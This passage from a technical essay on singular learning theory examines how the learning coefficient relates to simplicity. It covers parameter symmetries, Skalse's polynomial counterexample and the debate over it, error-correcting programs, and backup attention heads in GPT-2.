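Permutations and rescalings do not account for these extra freedoms, which Zhao and colleagues call hidden symmetries. In their example, the unit ReLU(ax + b) computes the zero function at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. They also cite Grigsby and others, who proved that the number of directions in which the function changes can vary within a single solution set. Grigsby and others also found in experiments that a ReLU network is less likely to have hidden symmetries if it has many input dimensions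 and wide layers, and more likely if it is deep.

The toy model in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* has both kinds of degeneracy. This small network compresses six inputs into two dimensions and then approximately reconstructs them. Each input has a two-dimensional vector and a bias, which makes 18 weights. Rotating all the vectors together never changes the output, so the loss is flat in one direction everywhere. In one solution the six vectors form a hexagon, and λ is 17/2 = 8.5. In another, five vectors form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. That frees three more weights, the sixth vector and its bias, and λ falls to 7. The rotation contributes equally to both solutions, so the whole difference of 1.5 comes from the ignored input. The pentagon has a higher loss, 0.069 against the hexagon's 0.048.

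Spare units can lower λ without any loss of accuracy. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives a formula for networks with one hidden layer. In general it is only an upper bound, but for tanh networks with a single input it agrees with the exact value. Take four tanh units without biases, so that

f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x) + a₃·tanh(b₃x) + a₄·tanh(b₄x)

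A function that needs all four units has λ = 8/2 = 4. For a function that needs only three, the formula gives 3.25.

This number comes from solutions where units 3 and 4 together compute what one unit would, with b₃ = b₄. The sum a₃ + a₄ has to be right, which adds 1/2 to λ, but the split between the two is free and adds nothing. The weighted average of b₃ and b₄ also has to be right, which adds another 1/2. If the average stays fixed while b₃ and b₄ move apart by a small gap g, the output changes only in proportion to g², so the loss rises as g⁴, which adds 1/4. The pair contributes 1.25 in total, where two different units would contribute 2, and the other two units together contribute 2.

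The gap g is degenerate without being a symmetry, because any nonzero gap changes the function slightly when both outgoing weights are nonzero. This illustrates Murfet's point that "symmetry" is too narrow a word. The gap's degeneracy also makes duplicating a unit more degenerate than switching one off. If a₄ = 0, the idle unit adds 1/2 and the total is 3.5, compared with 3.25 for a duplicated unit. At a million examples, the drop from 4 to 3.25 amounts to 10.4 nats.

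The reduction is much larger when there are many idle units. Kurumadani explains the formula as a shopping problem. For tanh with one input and one output, k idle units provide k coins. The items for sale are the odd powers of x in the series for tanh, and each item's price is its exponent (1, 3, 5 and so on). Buying an item means having to keep the coefficient of that power at zero. Higher powers are more expensive because they hardly affect the output when the incoming weights are small. The coins go to the cheapest items first, and the idle units add half the number of items bought to λ.

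With 100 idle units, the budget covers exactly ten items, since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100. They add 5 to λ, although they have 200 weights. A function that needs three units therefore has a λ of 8 in a network with 103 units, while a function that needs all 103 has a λ of 103. (A different arrangement, in which the spare units duplicate a working one, has the lower λ when there are fewer than nine.)

Something similar happens when a network multiplies matrices. Kurumadani quotes the known values for a linear network made of two d × d matrices. If their product is zero and d is even, λ is 3d²/8. If the product is invertible, the generic rule gives λ = d²/2. The mixing symmetry is the same in both cases, but the individual matrices can vary in more ways when their product is zero.

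In all these examples, the extra degeneracy depends on how much of the network the function needs. This has some connection with program length, because a three-unit function takes six numbers to write down instead of 206. But a function with a short program can still need many units. The sum of tanh(jx) for j = 1 to 100 fits on one line but needs 100 different units. In a network with 100 units, its λ is 100, the same as for a function with 200 random weights.

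### Sharpness changes under rescaling but λ does not

Rescaling had earlier posed a problem for the idea, proposed by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that rescaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Multiplying the first layer's weights by a factor α and dividing the second layer's by α multiplies the curvature in the second layer's directions by α².

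In the two-weight network with the loss (ab − 1)², the largest curvature at a solution is 2(a² + b²). At (1, 1) this is 4, and at (1000, 0.001) it is about two million. The network computes f(x) = x at both points, so the difference in sharpness cannot affect generalisation.

Dinh and colleagues also proved that volume is no better as a measure of flatness if the weights can be arbitrarily large. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every nonzero minimum lies in a connected region of infinite volume where the loss stays within a given tolerance. Their results rule out these definitions of flatness as explanations of generalisation, but the minima that training finds may still be flat in a sense that accounts for rescaling.

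λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001), because rescaling is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates and so affects only the constant in the volume law. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the corresponding result for analytic changes, with the condition that the solution lies in the interior of the allowed region of weights.

But the constant can be very large. If the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume of the neighbourhood by 2^1000. With a uniform prior, this lowers the free energy by 693 nats without changing λ or the function.

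Rescaling the weights can change practical estimates of λ, even though it leaves λ itself unchanged. Lau and colleagues estimate λ using a random walk through the weights near a solution. Gradient steps pull the walk towards low loss, random noise keeps it moving, and a further term draws it back towards the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by n/log n. After a large rescaling, the loss is far steeper in some directions than in others, so a step small enough for the steep directions is too small to explore the gentle ones in a reasonable time.

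Lau and colleagues tested this by rescaling two neighbouring layers of small ReLU networks by factors that ranged over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant to within statistical error. To get this result, they calculated each layer's step size from the rescaling factor they had just applied. In a trained network nobody knows the right factors in advance, and Lau and colleagues say that the step sizes would have to adapt during sampling. The test therefore shows that rescaling can leave the estimate unchanged when the correct scales are known, but not that it does so for ordinary estimates. This matters most when comparing networks whose layers have very different scales.

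### Networks without the symmetries

Another way to find out what symmetries do is to build networks without them, which Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) did in two ways in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. In the first, they fixed a random subset of each unit's incoming weights at random values, using a different subset for each unit. These constants were typically much larger than the trainable weights. Two units can no longer swap places because their constants are in different positions. In the second, they left the weights alone and replaced the activation function with one that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix.

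They proved that the new activation function removes permutations and rescalings. They also proved that the fixed weights remove permutations when the constants are zero. They believe, but did not prove, that nonzero constants remove rescalings too.

The clearest effect was on the paths between solutions. Lim and colleagues trained pairs of networks independently and measured the barrier between them, which is how much higher the loss was halfway between the two networks than at the two ends. For a wide image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average barrier was 2.64. It fell to 0.51 when an algorithm first reordered the units of one network to match the other, and to 0.03 in networks with fixed weights. The new activation function was less effective, leaving a barrier of 1.49.

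They also measured the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones in 300 networks of each type. The loss fell steadily all the way in 26% of the standard networks, 87% of those with the new activation function and all of those with fixed weights. So the generic symmetries, or something that disappears along with them, account for much of the ruggedness of the usual loss landscape.

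Fixed weights also sometimes helped Bayesian training. These experiments approximated the posterior with a single bell-shaped peak, which can cover only one of the permuted copies. With this method, a 16-layer network reached only 14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without fixed weights and 55% with them. A 20-layer network of a more modern design reached 82% either way. The 16-layer network improved because fixing weights made the posterior easier to approximate or the network easier to train, so its improvement is not evidence that symmetry changes which functions a Bayesian learner prefers.

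The results on generalisation are harder to interpret. Networks that classify scientific papers by their citation links had the following average accuracies, as did a large collection of small image classifiers:

| Network | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Citation network, standard | 84.6% | 71.6% |
| Citation network, new activation function | 70.8% | 70.1% |
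| Citation network, fixed weights | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| Image classifier, standard | 74.8% | 73.8% |
| Image classifier, fixed weights | 64.0% | 64.0% |

In the citation task, removing the symmetries cut the gap between training and held-out accuracy from 13 points to less than one. The gap shrank because the networks fitted the training data less well, and their held-out accuracy also fell slightly. The image classifiers with fixed weights lost about ten points of both training and held-out accuracy. Networks can generalise without permutation symmetry, as one would expect if the symmetry contributes equally to nearly all functions, but the experiments provide no evidence that removing it improves generalisation.

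Fixing weights also affected more than the symmetries. Lim and colleagues report that standard image classifiers took 11 epochs, or passes through the data, to reach a training accuracy of 70%, while the most asymmetric ones took up to 72 epochs. They also trained models to predict a classifier's accuracy from its weights. Some of these models ignore the order of the units by design, so permutations don't change their predictions, but they still predicted accuracy better for the networks with fixed weights. One such model explained 94% of the variance in accuracy for these networks and 86% for standard ones.

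The design also doesn't separate generic symmetry from the local kind. A unit in a standard network can become idle if all its outgoing weights go to zero. Fixing weights often prevents this, because some of the outgoing weights are then nonzero constants. The experiments may therefore have removed part of the degeneracy that distinguishes between functions. Lim and colleagues also did not measure λ or the complexity of the functions their networks learned. A more precise test would remove the permutations and rescalings but still let units become idle or merge.

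## A polynomial model in which the learning coefficient ignores simplicity

Joar Skalse, who had studied generalisation in neural networks some years earlier, published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in November 2023. Several introductions to the theory had given readers the impression that it explains why neural networks generalise. Skalse argues that it does not:

1. How a learner generalises depends on its inductive bias, meaning which functions it prefers among those that fit the data.
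2. A Bayesian learner's prior over the weights and its parameter-function map together determine its inductive bias.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both the prior and the map.
4. So the theory cannot explain how a learner generalises.

To support the third premise, Skalse constructs a model that satisfies the theory's assumptions but is supposed to prefer complicated functions. It has 15 weights and computes polynomials of degree 4:

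f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. The only training point has input 1 and output 1, so the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse considers the constant 1 the simplest of these, but says that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged. On this account the model is biased towards complexity and should generalise worse than an ordinary polynomial with one weight per coefficient.

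### The value of λ in Skalse's model

Suppose first that the data contain at least five different inputs, enough to determine all five coefficients. The loss is then, up to constant factors, the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. No two coefficients share a weight, so their λ's add.

A coefficient that should be zero adds a squared product of weights to the loss, and this term has a λ of 1/2 however many weights are in the product. If the coefficient should be 1, none of its weights can be zero at a solution, so the loss rises quadratically in one direction and is flat in the others, which again gives 1/2. The five coefficients therefore give a total λ of 5/2 for x⁴, for the constant 1 and for every other polynomial the model can express. An ordinary polynomial with five free coefficients has the same λ.

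Counting flat directions gives a different answer because the directions can't all be combined. Setting θ₁ to 1 and the other 14 weights to zero gives x⁴, and any one of those 14 weights can change alone without affecting the function. Setting the last five weights to 1 and the rest to zero gives the constant 1. Here θ₁ has to stay at zero, nine other weights can each change alone, and the last five can move together in four independent directions that keep their product at 1. That makes 13 flat directions, one fewer than for x⁴. If a solution could move along any combination of its flat directions, λ would be 1/2 for x⁴ and 1 for the constant.

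Changing θ₂ and θ₃ together produces an x³ term, although changing either one alone does not. At a typical point of either solution set, the weights can move freely in exactly ten directions, and the remaining five directions give λ = 5/2.

A commenter made the same mistake about an earlier version of the post, in which the constant term was a single weight and the coefficient of x⁴ was the product of five. The commenter objected that the constant solution had "14 local degrees of freedom" and therefore by far the lowest λ. Skalse agreed that the parameters were the wrong way around and reversed them. But λ is 5/2 for both functions in both versions.

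The multiplicity m does differ. A squared product of k weights has m = k, and the values of m − 1 add across coefficients. For x⁴, the four zero coefficients contribute 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so m = 11. For the constant, they contribute 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so m = 7. In the free energy formula, this difference gives x⁴ an advantage of 4 log log n, or 10.5 nats at a million examples.

The constants in the formula cancel more than half of that. If the weights are uniformly distributed between −2 and 2 and the loss is the sum of squared errors in the coefficients, the actual advantage at a million examples is about 4.8 nats. Filan suggests in the interview with Murfet that the constant term could easily matter more than log log n, and Murfet calls the log log n term "very tricky".

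Skalse also doubts that crossings, which raise m here, matter much in practice. The post's example is a loss equal to the smaller of |x| and |y|. Its zero set is a pair of crossing axes, as it is for x²y². Let x and y lie between −1 and 1. For x²y² with a tolerance of 10⁻¹², 69% of the acceptable region lies in the central square where |x| and |y| are both below 0.1. For Skalse's loss the figure is 10% at any small tolerance, because the arms of the cross don't widen towards the centre. Watanabe's theorems assume that the loss is analytic, which excludes kinks like those in Skalse's loss. ReLU networks have kinks too, but Skalse doesn't think this matters much by itself, since smooth functions can approximate ReLU. Skalse does see a possible problem when the theory combines the assumption of analyticity with unlimited data.

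### One data point

With Skalse's single data point, the loss is the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the five coefficients. Since θ₁ is one of the coefficients, it can compensate for any change in the others. The zero-loss settings therefore form a smooth 14-dimensional surface, and λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere on it. The surface contains x⁴, the constant 1 and every mixture of the two, such as 0.3x⁴ + 0.7, so a learner can move continuously from one to the other without raising the loss.

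This is a problem for the example. Only one function fits when there is enough data to determine all the coefficients. Many functions fit a single data point, but they all have the same λ.

The model is still biased toward x⁴ when data are scarce. With weights between −2 and 2, a product of five weights falls within 0.1 of zero about 32% of the time and within 0.1 of one about 2% of the time. A single weight is equally likely to fall near zero or one. Random weights therefore match every coefficient of x⁴ to within 0.1 about 17 times as often as they match those of the constant 1. This bias comes from the parameter-function map, and λ does not reflect it. That supports Skalse's advice to study the map directly, but not the claim that x⁴ has the lowest λ.

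### A version with powers

Replacing the products with powers makes λ differ between the functions. Liam Carroll, a mathematician who wrote an introductory series on the theory, distinguishes two ways in which a solution can be degenerate. The loss may not depend on some direction at all, or it may depend on it so weakly that its second derivative is zero. Powers produce the second kind. Consider the model

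f(x) = θ₀⁵ + θ₁⁴x + θ₂³x² + θ₃²x³ + θ₄x⁴

with data that again determine all five coefficients. If the coefficient θᵖ should be zero, the loss contains θ^(2p), which contributes 1/(2p) to λ. If it should be 1, the loss is quadratic near the solution and contributes 1/2. For x⁴ the total is

λ = 1/10 + 1/8 + 1/6 + 1/4 + 1/2 ≈ 1.14

For the constant 1, the first term changes from 1/10 to 1/2, which gives about 1.54. The table compares the two models at the most degenerate setting for each function.

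| Function | λ with products | m with products | λ with powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 1.54 |
| x | 2.5 | 8 | 1.52 |
| x² | 2.5 | 9 | 1.48 |
| x³ | 2.5 | 10 | 1.39 |
| x⁴ | 2.5 | 11 | 1.14 |

With powers, λ falls steadily as the degree rises, which is the order Skalse wanted. The difference of 0.4 in λ between x⁴ and the constant function amounts to 5.5 nats at a million examples, and this time the constant factors increase the advantage of x⁴. With weights between −2 and 2 and the same simplified loss, the weights that match x⁴ to the precision that a million examples require have about 1,350 times the prior probability of those that match the constant function. So Skalse is right that a low λ need not go with a simple function, although the 15-weight model does not show it.

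The version with powers still needs data that determine the coefficients. With the single data point (1, 1), θ₄ can again compensate for the other weights, and λ is 1/2 at every zero-loss setting.

The two models also don't separate λ from program length by much. The functions 1 and x⁴ both have programs too short for K to rank them reliably. Skalse suggests extending the example to a polynomial with 500,000 parameters, but even an exponent of 500,000 takes only about 19 bits to write. When Murfet asked which notion of simplicity Skalse meant, Skalse described one more intuitive than program length, in which x² looks like a less plausible guess than zero.

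### What the generalisation theorem promises

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed the third premise. The theory does take the parameter-function map into account, because λ depends on the map as well as on the data distribution and the prior. The two polynomial models differ only in their maps, and their λ's are different. A weaker form of the premise still holds. The theory's general theorems apply to a very wide class of maps, so we cannot use them alone to determine which functions a particular map makes degenerate.

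Foré also pointed out that the theory predicts how well a model generalises. For a large number of examples n, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the best possible error by about λ/n. In the model with powers, the excess is 1.14/n if the true function is x⁴ and 1.54/n if it is the constant 1. For an ordinary polynomial with five free coefficients, it is 2.5/n in both cases. With enough data, the model with powers has a lower expected error than the ordinary polynomial on either function, even though it favours the more complicated one.

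Skalse calls such results "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". The theorem guarantees good generalisation relative to the prior built into the model, but people care about generalisation on the problems they are likely to meet. If constants are common in the world and fourth powers are rare, a model that learns fourth powers faster has the wrong bias. Foré replied, in effect, that deep learning researchers want something the theory doesn't currently provide, and suggested retitling the post to say so.

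The disagreement is partly about how much data there is. Skalse argues that the puzzle is why networks generalise from relatively little data, since classical learning theory already guarantees generalisation from unlimited data for any learner that minimises its training error over a suitably limited class of functions. Murfet agrees that it is an open question whether results for unlimited data apply to large networks, but thinks experiments should settle it, and notes that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small sample sizes in the toy model of superposition.

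### Possible and actual generalisation

In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet accepted the main point of the polynomial example. We can imagine a model in which refining nearly correct weights takes many bits near the zero function and few near x². One weight is enough, as in f(x) = (1 − θ³)x². This model computes zero at θ = 1, where λ is 1/2, and x² at θ = 0, where λ is 1/6. Like the polynomial model with the random R built in, it does this by making the more complicated function part of the architecture.

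Murfet doesn't consider this a defect, because λ, unlike K, is meant to be relative to the model. Skalse replied that the example was meant to show that difference, and that we therefore can't use the theory's kind of complexity to draw conclusions about how a model will generalise.

Murfet then split the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, when classical criteria penalise every parameter. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, generalise on real data. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering the first, apart from some technical conditions and the gaps between Bayesian and ordinary training and between unlimited and realistic amounts of data. It does not answer the second. An answer would need results specific to neural networks, and the theory had only a few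 at the time, mainly for tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks.

Skalse agreed with this division and later added a note to the post saying that Murfet had clarified the post's point very well. But Skalse finds the first part less puzzling than Murfet does, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable model, so having very many possible functions does not prevent good generalisation.

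Murfet maintained that the theory at least reduces the second part to a more precise question. If we draw weights at random from the posterior, their expected loss on new data is approximately

G(n) ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best weights, and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the predictions vary across the posterior. Explaining why networks generalise on natural data then means explaining why L₀, λ and ν are low on such data. Murfet did not claim to know why they are. Skalse accepted that the reduction is relevant and far from trivial, but expects to get further by studying the parameter-function map.

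Murfet and Skalse also discussed whether the theory shows that networks obey Occam's razor, as the title of one of Carroll's posts states. Murfet said that they do in a formal sense, because the free energy formula trades accuracy against λ. Skalse asked whether the polynomial model would then obey Occam's razor too. It does in that formal sense, because the formula applies to any model that meets its conditions. A model can therefore obey the razor in this sense and still favor x⁴ over a constant.

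### Is the example pathological?

Carroll called the polynomial example "quite pathological" and expects λ and K to be reasonably well correlated in practice. As evidence, Carroll mentioned a small ReLU network in which the posterior put more weight on a solution that used one hidden unit than on one that used two.

Jesse Hoogland also thought the example might be pathological, and suggested this was because its flat directions come from generic symmetries, whereas the interesting ones in neural networks appear only at special weights. The calculation for the 15-weight model fits this explanation well. A product of k weights has k − 1 independent rescalings, which makes ten across the model. Removing those ten directions from the 15 leaves five, which gives λ = 5/2. Generic symmetry explains the whole value of λ, so λ cannot distinguish the functions.

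Hoogland's reason does not apply to the version with powers. That model has no rescaling symmetry, and its extra degeneracy is local. The loss is very flat in θ₀ near θ₀ = 0 but quadratic near θ₀ = 1. Local degeneracy can therefore also favour the more complicated function. Hoogland would need to identify a property that neural networks have and this model lacks to exclude such cases.

Hoogland proposed that in neural networks, simpler functions should have more local degeneracy, and that features of programs such as conditional statements, loops and composition should be visible in the geometry of the loss. Skalse replied that this is probably true of neural networks but depends entirely on how the model parameterises its functions. Hoogland agreed, and suggested that most details of an architecture might not matter, much as many microscopic details of a material don't affect its behaviour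 near a phase transition. Skalse doubted that the details matter so little, because convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, generalise noticeably differently from fully connected networks.

Skalse accepts the objection that the example is pathological, calling it "artificial and cherry-picked". One counterexample is still enough to show that mathematics alone does not guarantee that a low λ implies simplicity, but it doesn't show how often a low λ occurs without simplicity in trained networks.

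### Judging learning by the weights

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob objected to using K as the standard. He compared a learner to a photon, which follows the locally fastest path through a medium whether or not that path is the simplest. Predictions based on λ likewise depend on the loss landscape, but they can still be informative, and some have been confirmed. Vaintrob thinks we should understand a network's learning bias in terms of its weights, and consider program length only if it turns out to be related to them.

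Another commenter objected more bluntly that if networks learn functions with a low λ rather than functions with a short program, then the theory built on λ is the better theory of deep learning. The polynomial x⁴ has a lower λ than x², but this counts against the theory only if networks actually learn x².

Skalse answered that networks usually learn functions with low K, since otherwise they would not generalise well. This assumes that the functions behind real problems tend to have short programs, which Skalse acknowledges is an empirical claim, not a theorem. Explaining generalisation then requires showing how the functions networks tend to learn match the ones people find plausible, and Skalse thinks people's expectations largely follow computational complexity. So the disagreement with Vaintrob is mostly about what needs explaining. λ can help predict which weights a learner will reach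 even if it is unrelated to program length, but predicting that those weights will work well on new problems requires a further assumption about the problems.

They also disagreed about training. Skalse regards gradient descent as close to Bayesian sampling, while Vaintrob thinks the difference matters much more than people realise. Vaintrob's example was networks trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after a division), which sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution exists. Skalse replied that memorising solutions have some posterior probability, so even a Bayesian sampler would sometimes find them. Settling this would require comparing how often training and sampling each find these solutions, and neither cited such a comparison.

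### What each side concedes

Skalse does not question Watanabe's theorems and considers low λ "almost certainly" correlated with simplicity in neural networks, but objects that this correlation has to be added as an assumption. Skalse also argues that anyone who adds the assumption that the parameter-function map favours simple functions no longer needs λ to explain generalisation. That may be right for the broad question of why networks generalise, but λ could still help with narrower questions. Skalse expects the theory to be useful for studying sudden changes during training.

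In comments posted as logical lunatic, Skalse also acknowledges the opposite kind of exception to the correlation, where a function has a short program but little volume. One example is the identity function on bit strings, which copies each input bit to the matching output bit. A fully connected network trained to copy only odd binary numbers will not reliably copy even ones. Another example is the function that recognises palindromes. Skalse attributes such failures to patterns that have no simple representation in the network, and sees much of the work on new architectures as an attempt to make more patterns easy to represent.

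Murfet said that Skalse's criticism of how people had presented the theory was fair. He had met researchers who believed it already explained why neural networks in particular generalise. He now thought the theory was mainly useful for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in networks.

In the interview with Filan six months later, Murfet described a more limited use for λ. When training could take either of two similar next steps, one simpler and one more accurate, λ can help predict which one the posterior will favor, and experiments can check whether gradient descent favors the same one. Filan concluded that researchers should find out which kinds of solution have a low λ, and Murfet agreed.

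## Longer programs that are more degenerate than shorter ones

The functions in Skalse's polynomial example all have programs too short to rank by length. *Simple versus Short* is a clearer test, because its model's parameters belong to the symbols of a program. In this model, a program that corrects its own errors can have a lower λ than a shorter program for the same function.

### A program read with errors

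A universal machine stores on a tape the code of the program it is running, and reads that tape repeatedly. Murfet supposes that the machine has a small chance of misreading a symbol each time. For instance, it may read a 0 in the code as a 1 with probability ε, and each symbol has its own ε. These probabilities are the model's continuous parameters, like the weights of a network. An ordinary program is the point where they are all zero.

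Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, develop the model in full. The machine runs the program for a fixed number of steps and gives a yes-or-no answer, which then has a small fixed chance of flipping. The data contain the same flips, so the predictions are exactly right when misreadings never spoil the answer. If misreadings spoil it with probability p, the loss rises as p². (Without the flips the loss would rise in proportion to p, which would double every λ below and leave the comparisons unchanged.)

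If the machine never uses a symbol, that symbol's ε has no effect on the loss and adds nothing to λ. If misreading the symbol once is enough to spoil the answer, p is proportional to ε and the loss to ε², so the symbol adds 1/2. This creates a real bias toward short programs.

If the machine runs the program three times, reading the symbol once per run, and takes a majority vote, the answer is wrong only when at least two readings are wrong, so p = 3ε² − 2ε³. With ε = 0.01, p falls from 0.01 to about 0.0003. For small ε, the loss is about 9ε⁴, so by the rule for powers the symbol adds only 1/4.

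In general, a symbol adds at most 1/(2(s + 1)) if the program can correct any s misreadings of it. *Simple versus Short* gives a weaker bound, 1/(s + 2), which is 1/3 for a single misreading. Its proof expands the loss in powers of ε, where each coefficient is a sum of products of two factors. A factor is zero unless it involves at least s + 1 misreadings. The post applies this to only one factor in each product, but it holds for both, so the coefficients of all powers below 2(s + 1) are zero. Murfet and Troiani use the sharper bound.

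### A program of 100 symbols against one of 120

A program has a λ of 50 if it has 100 binary symbols and each can make the answer wrong on some input when the machine misreads it once. Errors from different symbols add up and can't cancel, because probabilities are never negative.

Suppose 20 more symbols make the machine run this program three times and take a vote. The original 100 symbols now add at most 1/4 each. The 20 new symbols are unprotected, so they may add the full 1/2 each. The total is at most 100/4 + 20/2 = 35, so the longer program is more degenerate. The post's weaker bound gives 43.3, which leads to the same conclusion.

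At a million examples, a difference of 15 in λ amounts to 207 nats of free energy. The constants cancel about two thirds of that, leaving the longer program with an advantage of about 70 nats if priors are uniform, each symbol is read once per run and the loss is exactly p². Under the same assumptions, the shorter program has the lower free energy below about 9,000 examples. A prior that halved a program's probability for every extra symbol would reduce the longer program's advantage by another 14 nats.

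More runs lower λ further, at the price of running time. The table assumes that the voting code stays at 20 symbols.

| Runs | Misreadings always corrected | λ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 0 | 50 | 1× |
| 3 | 1 | at most 35 | about 3× |
| 5 | 2 | at most 26.7 | about 5× |
| 9 | 4 | at most 20 | about 9× |

All of these programs compute the same function, so K is the same for all of them. The example shows that the posterior can favour a longer program for a function over a shorter one, but not that it favours functions with a higher K.

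A function with a higher K can have a lower λ in this model, because K doesn't depend on running time, while λ can be lower for programs fast enough to repeat within the time limit. Suppose two functions fit the data equally well. The shortest program for one has 100 symbols and uses all the available steps, while the shortest for the other has 150 symbols but uses under a third of them. Only the 150-symbol program can run three times, and with the voting code its λ is at most 150/4 + 20/2 = 47.5. If the first function has no faster program of similar length, its λ is higher than the second function's.

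### What the example assumes

The vote works because the machine's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If a misread symbol stayed wrong for all three runs, they would all fail together and the vote would not help. Murfet and Troiani describe their model of noise as unusual. In this model, even intermediate results are uncertain, since the machine in effect recomputes each one from new readings every time it needs it.

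A misreading must also damage no more than one run. This is a strong requirement, because a wrong symbol could make the machine overwrite an earlier result or jump straight to a final answer. Murfet and Troiani say that simple voting may be useful if something protects the correction mechanism. They add that a program can never correct an error in the final step, which writes the answer, because no steps remain. The calculation above counts the voting code in full, but it still assumes that errors in the first 100 symbols cannot disrupt the vote. Murfet and Troiani's theorem covers only the errors one chooses to allow, and they do not claim that voting lowers λ when every kind of error is possible.

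They also analyse an actual machine, which decides whether a string of A's and B's contains an A. Its code has six rules, with 30 possible misreadings. They ran it for two steps on the six strings of length one or two and found that 24 of the misreadings never make the answer wrong on their own. If only those 24 can occur, λ is at most 24/4 = 6, compared with the usual bound of 12. The other six add at most 1/2 each, so λ for the whole machine is at most 9, compared with the usual 15. Nobody designed this machine to correct errors. Some of its robustness comes from rules it never reaches in two steps, which is closer to unused code than to error correction. But some pairs of these 24 misreadings make the answer wrong, so not all of the 24 are irrelevant.

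λ also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani imagine one that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of computing it, which would hide any error correction in that part. For K, the invariance theorem limits how much such choices matter. No comparable theorem exists for λ, and they say it is unclear what one could even state.

### From code symbols to weights

If a weight in a neural network is slightly wrong, it is wrong in the same way every time the network uses it, so running the same weights three times does not correct the error. To correct it, the network would need a second component with its own weights.

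As a simple model of such a backup, suppose that two components have k weights each and that the output is wrong only if both components are, by an amount proportional to the product of their errors. Let u and v be the deviations of their weights from the correct values. The loss is then |u|²·|v|², which has λ = k/2 and m = 2. A component without a backup has the loss |u|², with λ = k/2 and m = 1. The backup therefore doubles the number of weights in use but does not change λ. The only gain is the higher multiplicity, worth 2.6 nats at a million examples. Part of Murfet's conclusion still holds here, since a longer description need not raise λ, but the backup does not produce the large reduction that voting does.

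The backup also has to be perfect. If the output changes even slightly in proportion to each component's error, the loss is quadratic in all 2k weights and λ rises to k. A nearly perfect backup may still enlarge the region of good weights at realistic sample sizes, but this changes the constant in the volume law, not the exponent.

### Is description length still a fair summary?

A commenter on *Simple versus Short* thought the post overstated its case. The commenter wrote that, for typical models, Bayesian statistics is well understood as a bias towards short descriptions, with important caveats for neural networks. Murfet replied that the link between short descriptions and low free energy is specific to regular models, and that calling these typical is misleading in a discussion of machine learning, where most models are neural networks. He considers it a common mistake to apply intuitions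 from regular models to neural networks "with some caveats". He guesses that the biases of neural networks are much more complex than anything like description length.

Murfet also conceded that the example may not be typical, since it is neither a neural network nor a standard statistical model, and that it is unclear how far the observation generalises. This seems right. The example refutes the general claim that a lower λ means a shorter program, but it provides little evidence about how often that claim fails in neural networks.

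The disagreement is partly about whether to describe the program or its parameters. The longer program has more symbols, but its misreading probabilities need less precision. Ignoring constants, locating the parameters accurately enough for a million examples takes about λ log₂ n bits, which is roughly 1,000 bits for the 100-symbol program and at most 700 for the 120-symbol one. The posterior therefore favours the program whose parameters have the shorter description, even though the program itself is longer. The post predicted that singular learning theory would lead to a correct treatment of description length, and Urdshals and colleagues have since taken up that project.

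### Backup heads in language models

*Simple versus Short* says that nobody knows whether training favours error correction in neural networks, and suggests backup heads as a possible example. These are attention heads that seem to take over when researchers disable others.

The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help produce "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

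Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much more a head matters after the main heads are removed. Their score separates the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.67. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the compensation is specific to the loss of the main heads. In eight other models, circuit additions chosen by the same method also did better than random additions of equal size.

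Repair of this kind is common but incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested the heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text. Many heads in the later layers had backups, but disabling these heads still changed the output slightly but noticeably. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which found whole attention layers compensating for one another, calls this surprising. Self-repair protects the model against damage that never occurs in normal use, so it looks like a waste of parameters. The two-component model suggests one explanation, that a perfect backup may not increase λ, but real backups are imperfect.

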